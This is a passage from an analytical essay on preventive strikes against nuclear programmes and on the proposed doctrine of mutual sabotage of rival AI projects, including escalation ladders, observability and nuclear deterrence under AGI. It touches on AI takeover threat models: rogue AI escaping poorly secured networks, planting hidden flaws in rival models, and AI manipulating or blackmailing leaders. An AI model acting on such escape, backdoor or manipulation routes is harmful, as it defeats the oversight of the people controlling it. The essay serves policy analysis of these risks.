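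Defenders of the raid can reply that it forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, which Braut-Hegghammer accepts. The delay mattered because Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 before it had a bomb, and the war that followed let inspectors find and dismantle the programme. But Israel couldn't have counted on that in 1981. A leader in the AI race that sabotaged a rival's project would likewise gain time, but might no longer be able to see what the rival did with that time.

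Syria, by contrast, did not retaliate when Israel bombed its reactor at al-Kibar in September 2007. Syria was building the reactor with North Korean help and had not yet started operating it. President George W. Bush had declined to bomb it because he expected "severe blowback", but Syria bulldozed the remains and few foreign leaders complained. Israel didn't publicly acknowledge the raid until 2018, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

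The Belfer Center brief offers a plausible explanation for the difference. A country that has just started its programme may find rebuilding too expensive and suppliers too hard to replace, but one that already has the knowledge can rebuild faster, has more invested in the project, and may decide it needs a bomb to prevent the next attack. Syria depended heavily on one foreign-designed reactor, whereas Iraq had many scientists and plenty of money. On this view, an attack on a leading AI developer would resemble the attack on Iraq more than the one on Syria, because the researchers would still know how to build their systems.

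### Iran from Stuxnet to the war of 2026

The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, was the first major attack on Iran's enrichment programme. Riedl and Runge (2025) note that observers suspected Israel and the United States. Outside analysts estimated that the worm wrecked about a thousand centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Iran replaced them and kept expanding its programme, and no war followed. Because the sabotage was covert, Iran had a way to avoid retaliating, but the attack delayed the programme only briefly.

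In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an open attack on Iran's nuclear programme was less likely than the news suggested, because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. They also doubted that bombing would work, since Iran had spread its facilities over many sites and had the experts to rebuild them. Their forecast failed with the campaign of June 2025, but events have fitted their explanation quite well. Their theory treats earlier direct conflict as typically necessary for an attack, and Israel and Iran had struck each other directly for the first time in 2024.

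Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and American aircraft joined on 22 June. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire ended the fighting after twelve days. According to Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran*, a Romanian report that draws on Reuters, the campaign destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants at the centre of Iran's nuclear programme.

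What happened to the uranium is much less clear. Before the attack, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade and enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, hasn't been able to verify the stockpile since. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, reports that Iran had told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 they still didn't know exactly where the plant was, what condition it was in or whether it held nuclear material. They had lost access to nearly every declared site except Bushehr.

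The second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes. President Trump had said the 2025 attack "obliterated" the nuclear programme, yet Business Standard's *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes* (2026) reports that he named stopping an Iranian bomb as one of the main reasons for this war. An attacker can therefore have a reason to attack again if the first attack leaves the uranium and the experts in place.

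This time the war spread and didn't end quickly. Iran attacked targets in several Gulf states and shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. The two sides agreed a ceasefire in April and a memorandum of understanding in June (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026), but the June agreement soon broke down over the strait. In July, Trump declared the ceasefire over (Holland and Alashray, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*, 2026).

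CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that, as of 4 December 2026, Iran was refusing to reopen the strait until the other side met seven conditions. The US Navy was blockading Iranian ports and had turned back 163 vessels. Oil cost well over 30 per cent more than before the war, and Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government. The conflict began as an attempt to stop a weapons programme but had become a fight over shipping, which neither side could easily end with concessions on uranium.

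It is too early to say whether Iran will follow Iraq's path. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council in October that his agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged facilities. That is some evidence that the attacks have stopped or slowed the programme. But inspectors can't enter the sites, and Iraq's secret programme grew for years before outsiders understood its size. The attacks have also destroyed much of what inspectors used to monitor, and made it harder to know what Iran still has.

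### Data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, during the war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider (a company that rents out computing on an enormous scale). *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that the attack shut down two of the three groups of data centres in Amazon's Emirates region and disrupted banks, payment firms and a ride-hailing service.

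Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked the Bahrain site because it hosted computing for the American military. Amazon would not discuss this claim, and a contractor who works with the US Air Force said that classified work of that kind stays in facilities inside the United States. Iran wasn't trying to stop anyone from developing AI, so the attack offers no evidence that states will use force over AI itself.

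It does show how exposed data centres are. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) explains that guards, fences and cameras protect them against intruders but not missiles, and that they are too big to hide. Power failures and water from the fire-suppression systems added to the damage.

Repairs took much longer than Amazon's first updates suggested. Two days after the attack, the company said recovery in the Emirates was progressing, but Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported in mid-September that the sites in both countries were still offline. Later attacks may have added to the delay. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), though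 a claim by one side in a war is weak evidence.

The wider service survived because Amazon could tell customers to move their work to other regions. An AI developer could also move some of its work if it had enough spare chips elsewhere. A large training run that needs many thousands of chips in one place would be much harder to move, so an attacker might delay it for months. The attacker would still have to find every site capable of such a run, and the Iranian case shows how hard that can become after the first attack.

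### What the targets had in common

None of the countries whose nuclear facilities suffered serious damage in these attacks had nuclear weapons. Germany, Iraq, Syria and Iran could retaliate only with conventional force, and Syria chose not to retaliate. The attackers usually had a history of violent conflict with the target and far better air forces. In Norway, Iraq in 1981 and Syria, they could also do most of the damage by destroying a single plant.

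However, an attack was unlikely even when a state had no nuclear weapons. China in 1964, Pakistan in the early 1980s and North Korea in 1994 were tempting targets, but their rivals did not attack them. The record therefore suggests that a nuclear arsenal gives strong protection, but also that many governments refrain from attacking states that don't have one. It can't show how much of the protection comes from the weapons, because nuclear powers also tend to have large armies, many well-protected sites and powerful allies.

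The main exception is Israel, which already had nuclear weapons when Iraq fired Scud missiles at its Dimona reactor in 1991. The missiles missed by a wide margin, and Israel did not retaliate. Egypt had planned to bomb the same reactor in 1967. States without nuclear weapons have also fought nuclear powers over other issues, in sixteen wars between 1945 and 2010 by one widely used list. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers built to carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. A threat of nuclear retaliation is hard to believe when an attack does limited damage and the country making the threat would survive it.

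Sabotage may be easier to get away with than bombing. *Trump Inherits a Secret Cyberwar Against North Korean Missiles* (Sanger and Broad, 2017) reported that President Obama ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme in 2014, eight years after the country's first nuclear test. If the report is right, nuclear weapons did not protect North Korea from covert attacks, and no war followed. But the attacks didn't stop the programme, and in 2017 North Korea successfully tested missiles that could probably reach the United States.

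## Deterrence by threatening to sabotage AI projects

Most attacks on nuclear programmes only delayed them. A threat might achieve more than an attack if it persuaded a government never to start a dangerous project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states manage the competition over superintelligence in this way. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang headed Scale AI, which prepares training data, at the time. They introduced the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) for a condition in which rivals' threats of sabotage restrain any state's bid for AI dominance.

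### The proposal

The proposal is based on two fears. If the United States is close to building superintelligence, China may fear that the United States will lose control of the system, in which case everyone in China may die. It may also fear that the United States will keep control, which may leave China as helpless as the Aztecs were against the Spanish. China therefore has a reason to disable the project whichever outcome it thinks more likely, and the United States would have the same reason if China were ahead. American promises would ease both fears only if China believed that the United States would be both careful and peaceful.

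States would sabotage only some AI projects. The main example of one that would justify sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research with no people involved. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, distinguish this from today's research, in which AI assists people. They think a state that began a recursion could quickly leave its rivals far behind, or could lose control of the result.

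The possible attacks escalate in steps. Governments would start with espionage and covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. They could move on to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres or power supplies, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which treats mutual sabotage as one of several possible futures, also lists attacks on the supply of chips. Hendrycks and his co-authors regard physical attacks as a last resort.

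They suggest several ways to keep such a standoff stable. States would describe the escalation ladder in advance and discuss which projects they could not tolerate, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They would build large data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. They would also show one another enough of their work for a rival to distinguish a bid for dominance from a data centre that runs chatbots, and avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that a rival could mistake for preparation for such a bid.

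### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. MAD depends on nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still destroy the attacker's cities, known as a secure second strike. Under MAD, each side threatens to punish an attack after it happens, whereas under MAIM, each side threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, even if the project's owner has attacked nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption, but in the terms used here it is usually prevention, because the owner need not be about to attack.

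In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic that kept the nuclear peace. He argues that the superpowers avoided war during the Cold War because neither could carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM requires both sides to remain ready to carry one out. The difference is greatest when a government doesn't know what its rival is doing. A government with a secure second strike can wait, because it will still be able to retaliate later. Under MAIM, a government that waits too long may face a superintelligence able to block its attack.

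In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list other features of nuclear deterrence that MAIM lacks or may lack. Radar and satellites can detect a missile launch and show where it came from, and a nuclear counterattack is very likely to succeed. A government watching an AI project may not know when the project has become dangerous or whether sabotage would stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are holding MAIM to the wrong standard, because a state can sabotage a project without first suffering an attack and so doesn't need forces that can survive one. They add that the fear of sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

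They are right that MAIM doesn't need a second strike, but their claim about anonymity conflicts with their proposal to use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. A rival can't heed a warning if it doesn't know who sent it, and it may not even notice the warning, since a spoiled training run could look like an ordinary technical failure.

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The war that began five months later makes the comparison less encouraging. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, unlike the states that MAIM is mainly about.

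### Its relation to pivotal acts

MAIM would deter most pivotal acts by states. A government that wanted to shut down everyone else's AI would first have to build a very powerful system of its own, and its rivals would treat that as a bid for dominance. They would have no reason to exempt a well-meaning government, because they couldn't verify its intentions. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore accept premise 5 of the pivotal-act argument, that rivals will foresee the act and may strike first. They hope the prospect of such a strike will stop anyone from trying.

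The deterrent still relies on states being ready to attack other people's computers. It differs from a pivotal act mainly in scale and duration. A saboteur could use methods that states already have, and would stop one project without gaining control over the rest. But the target could start again, so sabotage would not end the acute risk period. States would have to keep their threats credible for as long as anybody might build rogue AI. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to need MAIM only for some years, until they can rely on a more stable system with better verification.

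In a related proposal, published in *Time* in 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international ban on frontier AI development, with participating countries willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, starts from this proposal. The airstrike Yudkowsky proposed would enforce a rule that many governments had agreed to, whereas under MAIM each rival could decide alone when to attack.

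### A prediction and a recommendation

Hendrycks and his co-authors say that MAIM is already the default, because states can sabotage one another's AI projects and would do so if they felt threatened enough. They also say that states should make this condition more stable. Someone could accept the first claim and still regard mutual sabotage as a disaster to avoid.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, separates the two claims. For simplicity, he treats the United States as the leader and China as the possible saboteur. He then divides the prediction into three steps.

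1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. If China expects this, it will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months.
3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

He gives the first step a probability of about 70 per cent, and the second and third about 60 per cent each, assuming the earlier steps hold. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent for the whole prediction.

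| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects to, but doesn't delay American AI by six months | 28% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States doesn't back down | 17% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States backs down | 25% |

The third outcome is the most dangerous because it leaves two nuclear powers in an open conflict that neither has agreed to end. It need not mean war, since the United States might carry on its work in better-protected data centres. On Delaney's figures, China's attacks are only somewhat more likely to lead to American restraint than to this outcome.

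Delaney's estimate of 25 per cent probably understates the chance that deterrence works, because the second step counts only attacks that take place. If the United States held back for fear of sabotage, China would not need to attack. He acknowledges that the United States might choose not to race, or at least not to race visibly.

MAIM probably doesn't describe the world yet. Abecassis asked in April 2025 why, apart from export controls, nobody seemed to be threatening or sabotaging AI projects. Some sabotage might be secret, but a threat can't deter a target that never hears it. Mazarr suggests one answer. American officials assume that they are ahead and will stay ahead, and most reports say that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. If so, both countries can sabotage each other's AI projects but don't yet fear those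 projects enough to do it.

### Seeing the danger in time

The first step requires that the American lead be large enough to threaten China and that China notice it. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the lead will be large. They wrote that China was only about six months behind and could probably steal the best American models. In a comment below their essay, a defender of MAIM replied that a gap of a few months could become a huge gap in ability once AI automated research. The defender also called stealing a model a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap. But theft also gives another government a system it might lose control of.

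China could also misjudge what it sees. According to Delaney, influential people there are more likely than Americans to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could fail to react until it is too late.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the United States and China would struggle to follow each other's progress. Spies and satellites can find chips and data centres, but a better algorithm leaves little for them to detect. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them. A breakthrough might also come faster than intelligence agencies could report it, and Chinese spies would have to watch at least a dozen American developers. Each government would have a reason to make its work look less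 advanced than it was. A government that caught foreign spies in a laboratory couldn't tell whether they had come to check on its progress or to steal its methods.

Misjudging a rival's AI project would be dangerous in either direction. A government that missed a real bid for dominance might never get another chance to stop it. Arnold also describes the opposite error, in which the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistakes this for such a bid, and sabotages the project.

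False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival makes a bid for dominance in 5 per cent of years, and that intelligence agencies detect 90 per cent of these bids but also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other years. They would then raise a correct alarm in 4.5 per cent of years and a false one in 9.5 per cent, so about two alarms in three would be false. A government that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a project that was not a bid for dominance.

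Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information raises the risk of war, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that governments would fear and misread one another even without a doctrine of sabotage, and that MAIM would at least encourage them to permit inspections. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* similarly treats visibility into rivals' projects as something states could improve.

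Hendrycks and his co-authors say that a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat applies to projects that cross a certain line, and without inspections the state can't tell whether a project has crossed it. The state could instead treat a refusal of inspections as grounds for sabotage, since everybody can see a refusal. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to proposing this when they say that a state which fortifies its projects and rejects transparency has revealed its hostile intentions. However, states also refuse inspectors for other reasons. Stalin would not have wanted foreigners touring Soviet factories in 1946 even without a bomb programme to hide.

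### Deciding to attack

Even if China does expect to lose its power, it still has to choose when to act, and Delaney notes that AI development offers no event as clear as a nuclear attack. The United States could use what strategists call salami slicing, adding chips and enlarging its training runs a little at a time so that no single step seemed worth a war. AI could also take over research gradually, first writing code, then running experiments and later choosing which ones to run.

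Rivals may act too late if they wait until AI research is fully automated before sabotaging a project. Abecassis thinks this would leave them almost no margin for error, because such research might produce a decisive weapon before they could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, by most projections, automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that inspections could make earlier limits enforceable. Abecassis prefers limits on the production of advanced chips or on the amount of computing power in one place, which outsiders can monitor more easily. Such limits would also delay some of the benefits of AI.

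Vague threats can sometimes deter. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without saying how destructive, and that no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead NATO to shoot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew NATO never would. But everyone would notice a blackout or a foreign jet, whereas China might have to guess whether an American laboratory had automated its research.

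China would also have to consider the American response. Wildeford and Delaney note that the US government's 2018 review of its nuclear policy suggested the country might answer a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They argue that threats of retaliation could deter a saboteur. A Chinese leader might accept some risk of American domination in a few years to avoid an immediate risk of nuclear war.

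This kind of deterrent could also fail by making both sides too quick to attack. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each country would watch the other with near-paranoid suspicion and neither would know when the critical moment had come. Arnold thinks this could produce the reciprocal fear of surprise attack that Schelling described.

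Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this fear would exist anyway, and that an agreed ladder of escalation makes sudden escalation less likely. A state could begin with a small cyberattack and leave time to negotiate. This is persuasive if takeoff lasts for years, but if it lasts for weeks, a government that starts with small attacks may not have time for larger ones. It therefore has a reason to skip the early steps that were meant to prevent sudden escalation.

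The critics also doubt that governments would see sabotage, such as bombing a data centre, as a legitimate response to training an AI model, which is a normal commercial activity. Hendrycks and Khoja regard a bid for total dominance as the aggression and sabotage as self-defence, and they expect opinion to change as officials come to understand superintelligence. They say people in 1930 would have found MAD absurd too. In 1950, General Anderson made a similar case for destroying Soviet atomic sites and lost his command for it. His argument alone was not enough to persuade his government, though that doesn't show he was wrong about self-defence.

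Some states may have less to lose from mutual sabotage than China does. Delaney suggests that Russia has more reason to attack, because it can't compete in AI by other means. Hendrycks and Khoja say that countries with weak AI programmes might even prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing their rivals' work. MAIM restrains such countries much less, because they have few AI projects for anyone to sabotage in return.

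### Making the leader stop

The third step depends on how much sabotage would achieve. Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere, or the algorithms, which researchers can remember or write down. If somebody spoils a training run, the developer can go back to the last good version. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips come in several types and belong to many companies, so one piece of malware would be hard to spread to them all, and operators could switch off the power when they noticed it.

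He also draws on *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, two exercises in which participants act out a race to superintelligence. The American and Chinese teams he saw often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, which slowed both sides but never halted AI development. If constant sabotage cut each country's speed by a third, a year's work would take 18 months and a four-month lead would grow to six months. The world would gain time for safety research, but the country behind would have no less to fear. Abecassis cautions that he has seen only a few such exercises, and they show what players do rather than what sabotage would accomplish.

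Critics and defenders disagree partly about how many targets there are. Mazarr thinks an attacker would have to hit hundreds of sites in the other country, which neither state could do without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise the few enormous data centres that do the most advanced training. These data centres are hard to put underground because they need so much cooling, and states could also block the fragile supply of new chips for months or years. The Iranian attacks on Amazon's data centres give both sides some support, because the damaged sites stayed offline for months but customers could move their work elsewhere.

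Sabotage can be useful without destroying anything. Delaney suggests that China might plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim that it had, so that the US armed forces could no longer trust the models with important tasks. This could be an effective way to prevent domination, but it is a poor way to prevent loss of control. Hidden flaws might make a model harder to control, so a saboteur that feared rogue AI could help to create it.

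A delay may also be too mild to deter anybody. Suppose a government values superintelligence at twenty times what an attempt would cost. If it simply compares expected costs and benefits, it will try unless sabotage has more than a 95 per cent chance of ruining the project. Rehman and colleagues add that a state loses its programme whether it gives in or suffers sabotage, so it has little extra to lose by carrying on. Abecassis concludes that an effective threat would probably have to include attacks on targets other than AI. But MAIM would then work by punishment, with a much higher risk of a wider war.

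Hendrycks and Khoja don't think MAIM has to stop every attempt. Even a determined state would have to spend money and time protecting its data centres, which would leave less for research. It might also choose safer methods if rivals threatened only the riskiest ones. But better-protected data centres could make later crises worse. *Against racing to AGI*, which is broadly favourable to mutual deterrence, warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. The December 2026 tests, in which OpenAI's models took over a well-defended simulated network, suggest that AI projects may still be some way from being that resistant. But developers could use the same models to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

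The United States might well prefer a settlement. Delaney observes that American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than dominating the world, and that China would probably accept limits on its own AI in return. An American president could present slowing AI development as a safety measure. But giving in to sabotage would look weak, and politicians who favoured confrontation could exploit that.

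This argument treats each country as a single decision-maker, although private companies make most of the important choices about American AI. A company that expected to profit enormously from superintelligence might continue when its government would prefer to stop, and Abecassis thinks governments might let companies continue for fear of losing their lead. China could threaten the company's data centres, but the American government would decide whether to retaliate for an attack, and it may not have known how far the company had got.

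### Whether states should strengthen the threat

Delaney tests the recommendation by comparing three possible futures. In the first, mutual sabotage between the United States and China escalates to nuclear war. In the second, the two countries agree to a long slowdown and eventually share the benefits of AI. In the third, China never attacks and the United States builds superintelligence alone. The choice between them depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help with alignment, and how much worse a shared future would be than one led by the United States.

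An invented example shows how these judgements combine. An American official values a future led by the United States at 100, a future shared with China at 80, and either a nuclear war or a rogue AI at zero. She thinks alignment has a 50 per cent chance of success in a race and a 75 per cent chance after a long slowdown. A race that leads to an American-led future is worth 50 to her, and a slowdown that leads to a shared future is worth 60 if it avoids war. She should prefer MAIM only if its chance of causing nuclear war is below one in six. If she thought extra time would raise the chance of alignment only to 60 per cent, the slowdown would be worth 48, and she would prefer the race even if MAIM carried no risk of war. A Chinese official would value the two futures differently.

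The two policies call for nearly opposite preparations. According to Delaney, a government that favours MAIM should put its data centres in remote places and avoid the highest level of computer security, so that rivals can see what it is doing and disable it without missiles. A government that would rather race should fortify its data centres, spread its training over many sites and threaten severe retaliation for any attack. Mazarr, who wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI, also favours dispersing and hardening it.

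Security weak enough to allow sabotage could also help terrorists obtain dangerous AI, which Hendrycks and his co-authors want to prevent. A network that Chinese intelligence can enter may be open to other intruders, and the AI might find it easier to escape. A government could try to protect its models from theft and escape while leaving its data centres exposed to physical attack, but that would rule out the quieter forms of sabotage and leave its rivals to rely on bombs.

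## Whether nuclear powers would fight over advanced AI

If China sabotaged an American AI project, or the United States a Chinese one, it would be attacking a country with nuclear weapons. States have rarely done that, but they have never faced a rival that seemed about to build superintelligence. Several political scientists who have studied the question think a war over AI is unlikely, but they are less sure this would remain true if leaders believed the strongest claims about what AI can do.

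### Preventing a monopoly and preserving one

In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Burdette and Demelash ask when a government would use force to keep AGI from a rival, or to keep it for itself. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes their framework's four variables in *Import AI 430* (2025): the expected shift in the balance of power, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by it, and whether the government thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable, either through war or through excessive demands once the rival has grown stronger.

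An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they expect this to happen quickly and whoever gets AGI first to stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that is behind can still hope to catch up and has less reason to attack.

Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

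Several differences between the two situations could explain this. A government that wants to stop a rival from getting AGI has to attack before anyone knows whether the rival will succeed, or how much AGI will be worth. A government that already has AGI knows what AGI can do. It may also have better cyberweapons than its target, which would make an attack easier and more likely to work. But it has less to fear than a government about to fall behind, and more to lose if the attack leads to nuclear war.

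A leader that used AGI to stop everyone else from building it would be preserving a monopoly, whatever its motives. The finding therefore suggests that the most likely attacker is the actor considering a pivotal act, and that the act is more likely to start a war than a rival's preemptive attack. That weakens premise 5 a little, but rivals can draw the same conclusion, which gives them more reason to attack first.

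RAND later revised the paper and renamed it *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The main finding in the first abstract is that "preventive war" is more likely to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one, while the revised abstract says this of "preventive attacks". Both call the probability of war low. A government could spoil a training run or bomb one data centre without starting a war, and the revised abstract gives no absolute probability for such attacks. Even a low probability of war could be high enough to worry about, since a 2 per cent chance of a war that would kill 500 million people, for example, amounts to 10 million deaths on average.

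### Whether AGI could disarm a nuclear power

A state would have most to fear from a rival's AGI if that AGI could make the state's nuclear weapons useless. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI is very unlikely to do this. In his earlier work on bargaining, he explained why a state might attack before power shifts against it, but here he argues, in effect, that AGI would shift power only slightly between nuclear powers.

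Thomas Schelling pointed out that a state with nuclear weapons can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, even without a powerful ally. Despite its enormous lead in warheads, tanks and money, the United States hasn't been able to force North Korea to stop developing nuclear weapons. Fearon infers that even explosive economic growth would not enable a country with AGI to conquer one with nuclear weapons.

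He compares war before the atomic bomb to wrestling, in which the stronger side can beat the weaker one even if it cares less about winning. He compares an intense conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if its army is weaker.

To escape this, a state with AGI would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack or stop nearly all of them from arriving. The surprise attack would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks at almost the same time. Suppose the target has 300 weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, and on average three weapons survive. For a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, the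 attacker would need about a 99.98 per cent chance against each weapon.

The attacker would also need to know that its chances were that good, and Fearon can't see how an AGI could work them out. Nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's whole arsenal, so the AGI would have no real test results to learn from, only simulations built on many assumptions. Some of the information it needs wouldn't exist yet. For example, if a general chooses between two plans by tossing a coin in private, no machine could predict his choice before he gives the order. The defender can also put out decoys. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from all the sensors such an attack requires may be beyond any computer.

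A cyberattack might disable many weapons at once by exploiting one flaw in a command system. Fearon answers that states can cut their command systems off from outside networks much more strictly, and could protect the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. The damage would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender repaired its communications.

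A state can also defeat missile defences with decoys and with missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid them by delivering nuclear weapons without missiles. Fearon suggests that a state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's country, as criminals smuggle drugs, or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could even move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake respectively.

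These ideas support Fearon's claim that nuclear deterrence would survive, but carrying out some of them would make the world more dangerous. If nuclear powers hid bombs in one another's cities, a thief might find one, or a false report of a hidden bomb might start a crisis. Fearon acknowledges that states could take new risks to restore the balance.

### What Fearon's argument leaves open

Fearon concedes that AGI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against the forces states have today. He doubts that modestly better odds would persuade a leader to plan one in peacetime, but thinks mutual fear could lead to one in an intense crisis. AGI might also help a state seize territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear opponent doesn't consider vital. For example, better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Fearon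 also has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, although he thinks nuclear weapons might then be among the lesser problems.

Most of his countermeasures take time. A state could improve its command systems during a ten-year takeoff, but it could hardly move its submarines or replace its missiles during one lasting a few weeks. However, the attacker would also need time. Fearon points out that even a brilliant weapon design requires manufacturing, training and thousands of small decisions before an army can use it. A fast takeoff in software might therefore leave the military balance unchanged for months or years, unless software alone could change it.

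Fearon expects AGI to do more harm by helping individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons, and by spreading propaganda that destroys trust. This worry comes from a list of five national security problems by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND. The fourth is that artificial entities with their own agency might threaten global security, and Fearon writes that he does not have "considered views" on it.

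Fearon's argument is therefore about AI that obeys its owner. A Chinese leader who accepts it has less reason to fear American domination, but could still fear that an American company will lose control of its system. This fear of rogue AI is the motive behind a pivotal act.

Fearon comes close to discussing pivotal acts. He complains that debates about AGI can turn into "Calvinball", a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If people may credit AGI with any ability that physics allows, he says, the only rational policy is to destroy all such research immediately, by force if necessary. He adds that racing to acquire these godlike powers would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with them. He means this to show that the premise is useless for making policy. Supporters of a pivotal act accept something close to the premise, and many accept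 a similar conclusion.

His argument also implies that a pivotal act could be dangerous for the state attempting it. If AGI can't disarm nuclear powers, a leading state that shuts down Chinese or Russian AI projects will be attacking countries that can still destroy its cities. It could reasonably hope that they wouldn't respond to a single raid on data centres with nuclear weapons, since nuclear powers have tolerated limited attacks before. But to end the danger of rogue AI, it might have to control the target's computers for decades. A government could see such control as a threat to its existence and bid very high in Fearon's auction to prevent it.

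### What leaders believe

A disarming strike that couldn't work might still tempt a leader who thought it could, or frighten one who thought a rival could carry it out. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that beliefs about AGI will affect stability more than how fast it approaches or what it turns out to do. Enthusiasts expect it to provide irresistible weapons, impenetrable defences, explosive growth or the power to manipulate other countries' politics. A leader who believes a rival is about to get any of these has a motive for a preventive attack, even if Fearon is right that none of them would cancel nuclear deterrence.

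Mueller doesn't conclude that war is likely, because a leader with a motive to attack must also decide that attacking is a good idea. Many hostile governments don't attack one another, and leaders tend to avoid large risks when they recognise them. The harm from a war between great powers is so obvious that Mueller expects it to remain the easiest kind of war to deter. He is more worried about small or hidden attacks, which can seem low-risk and deniable but then escalate.

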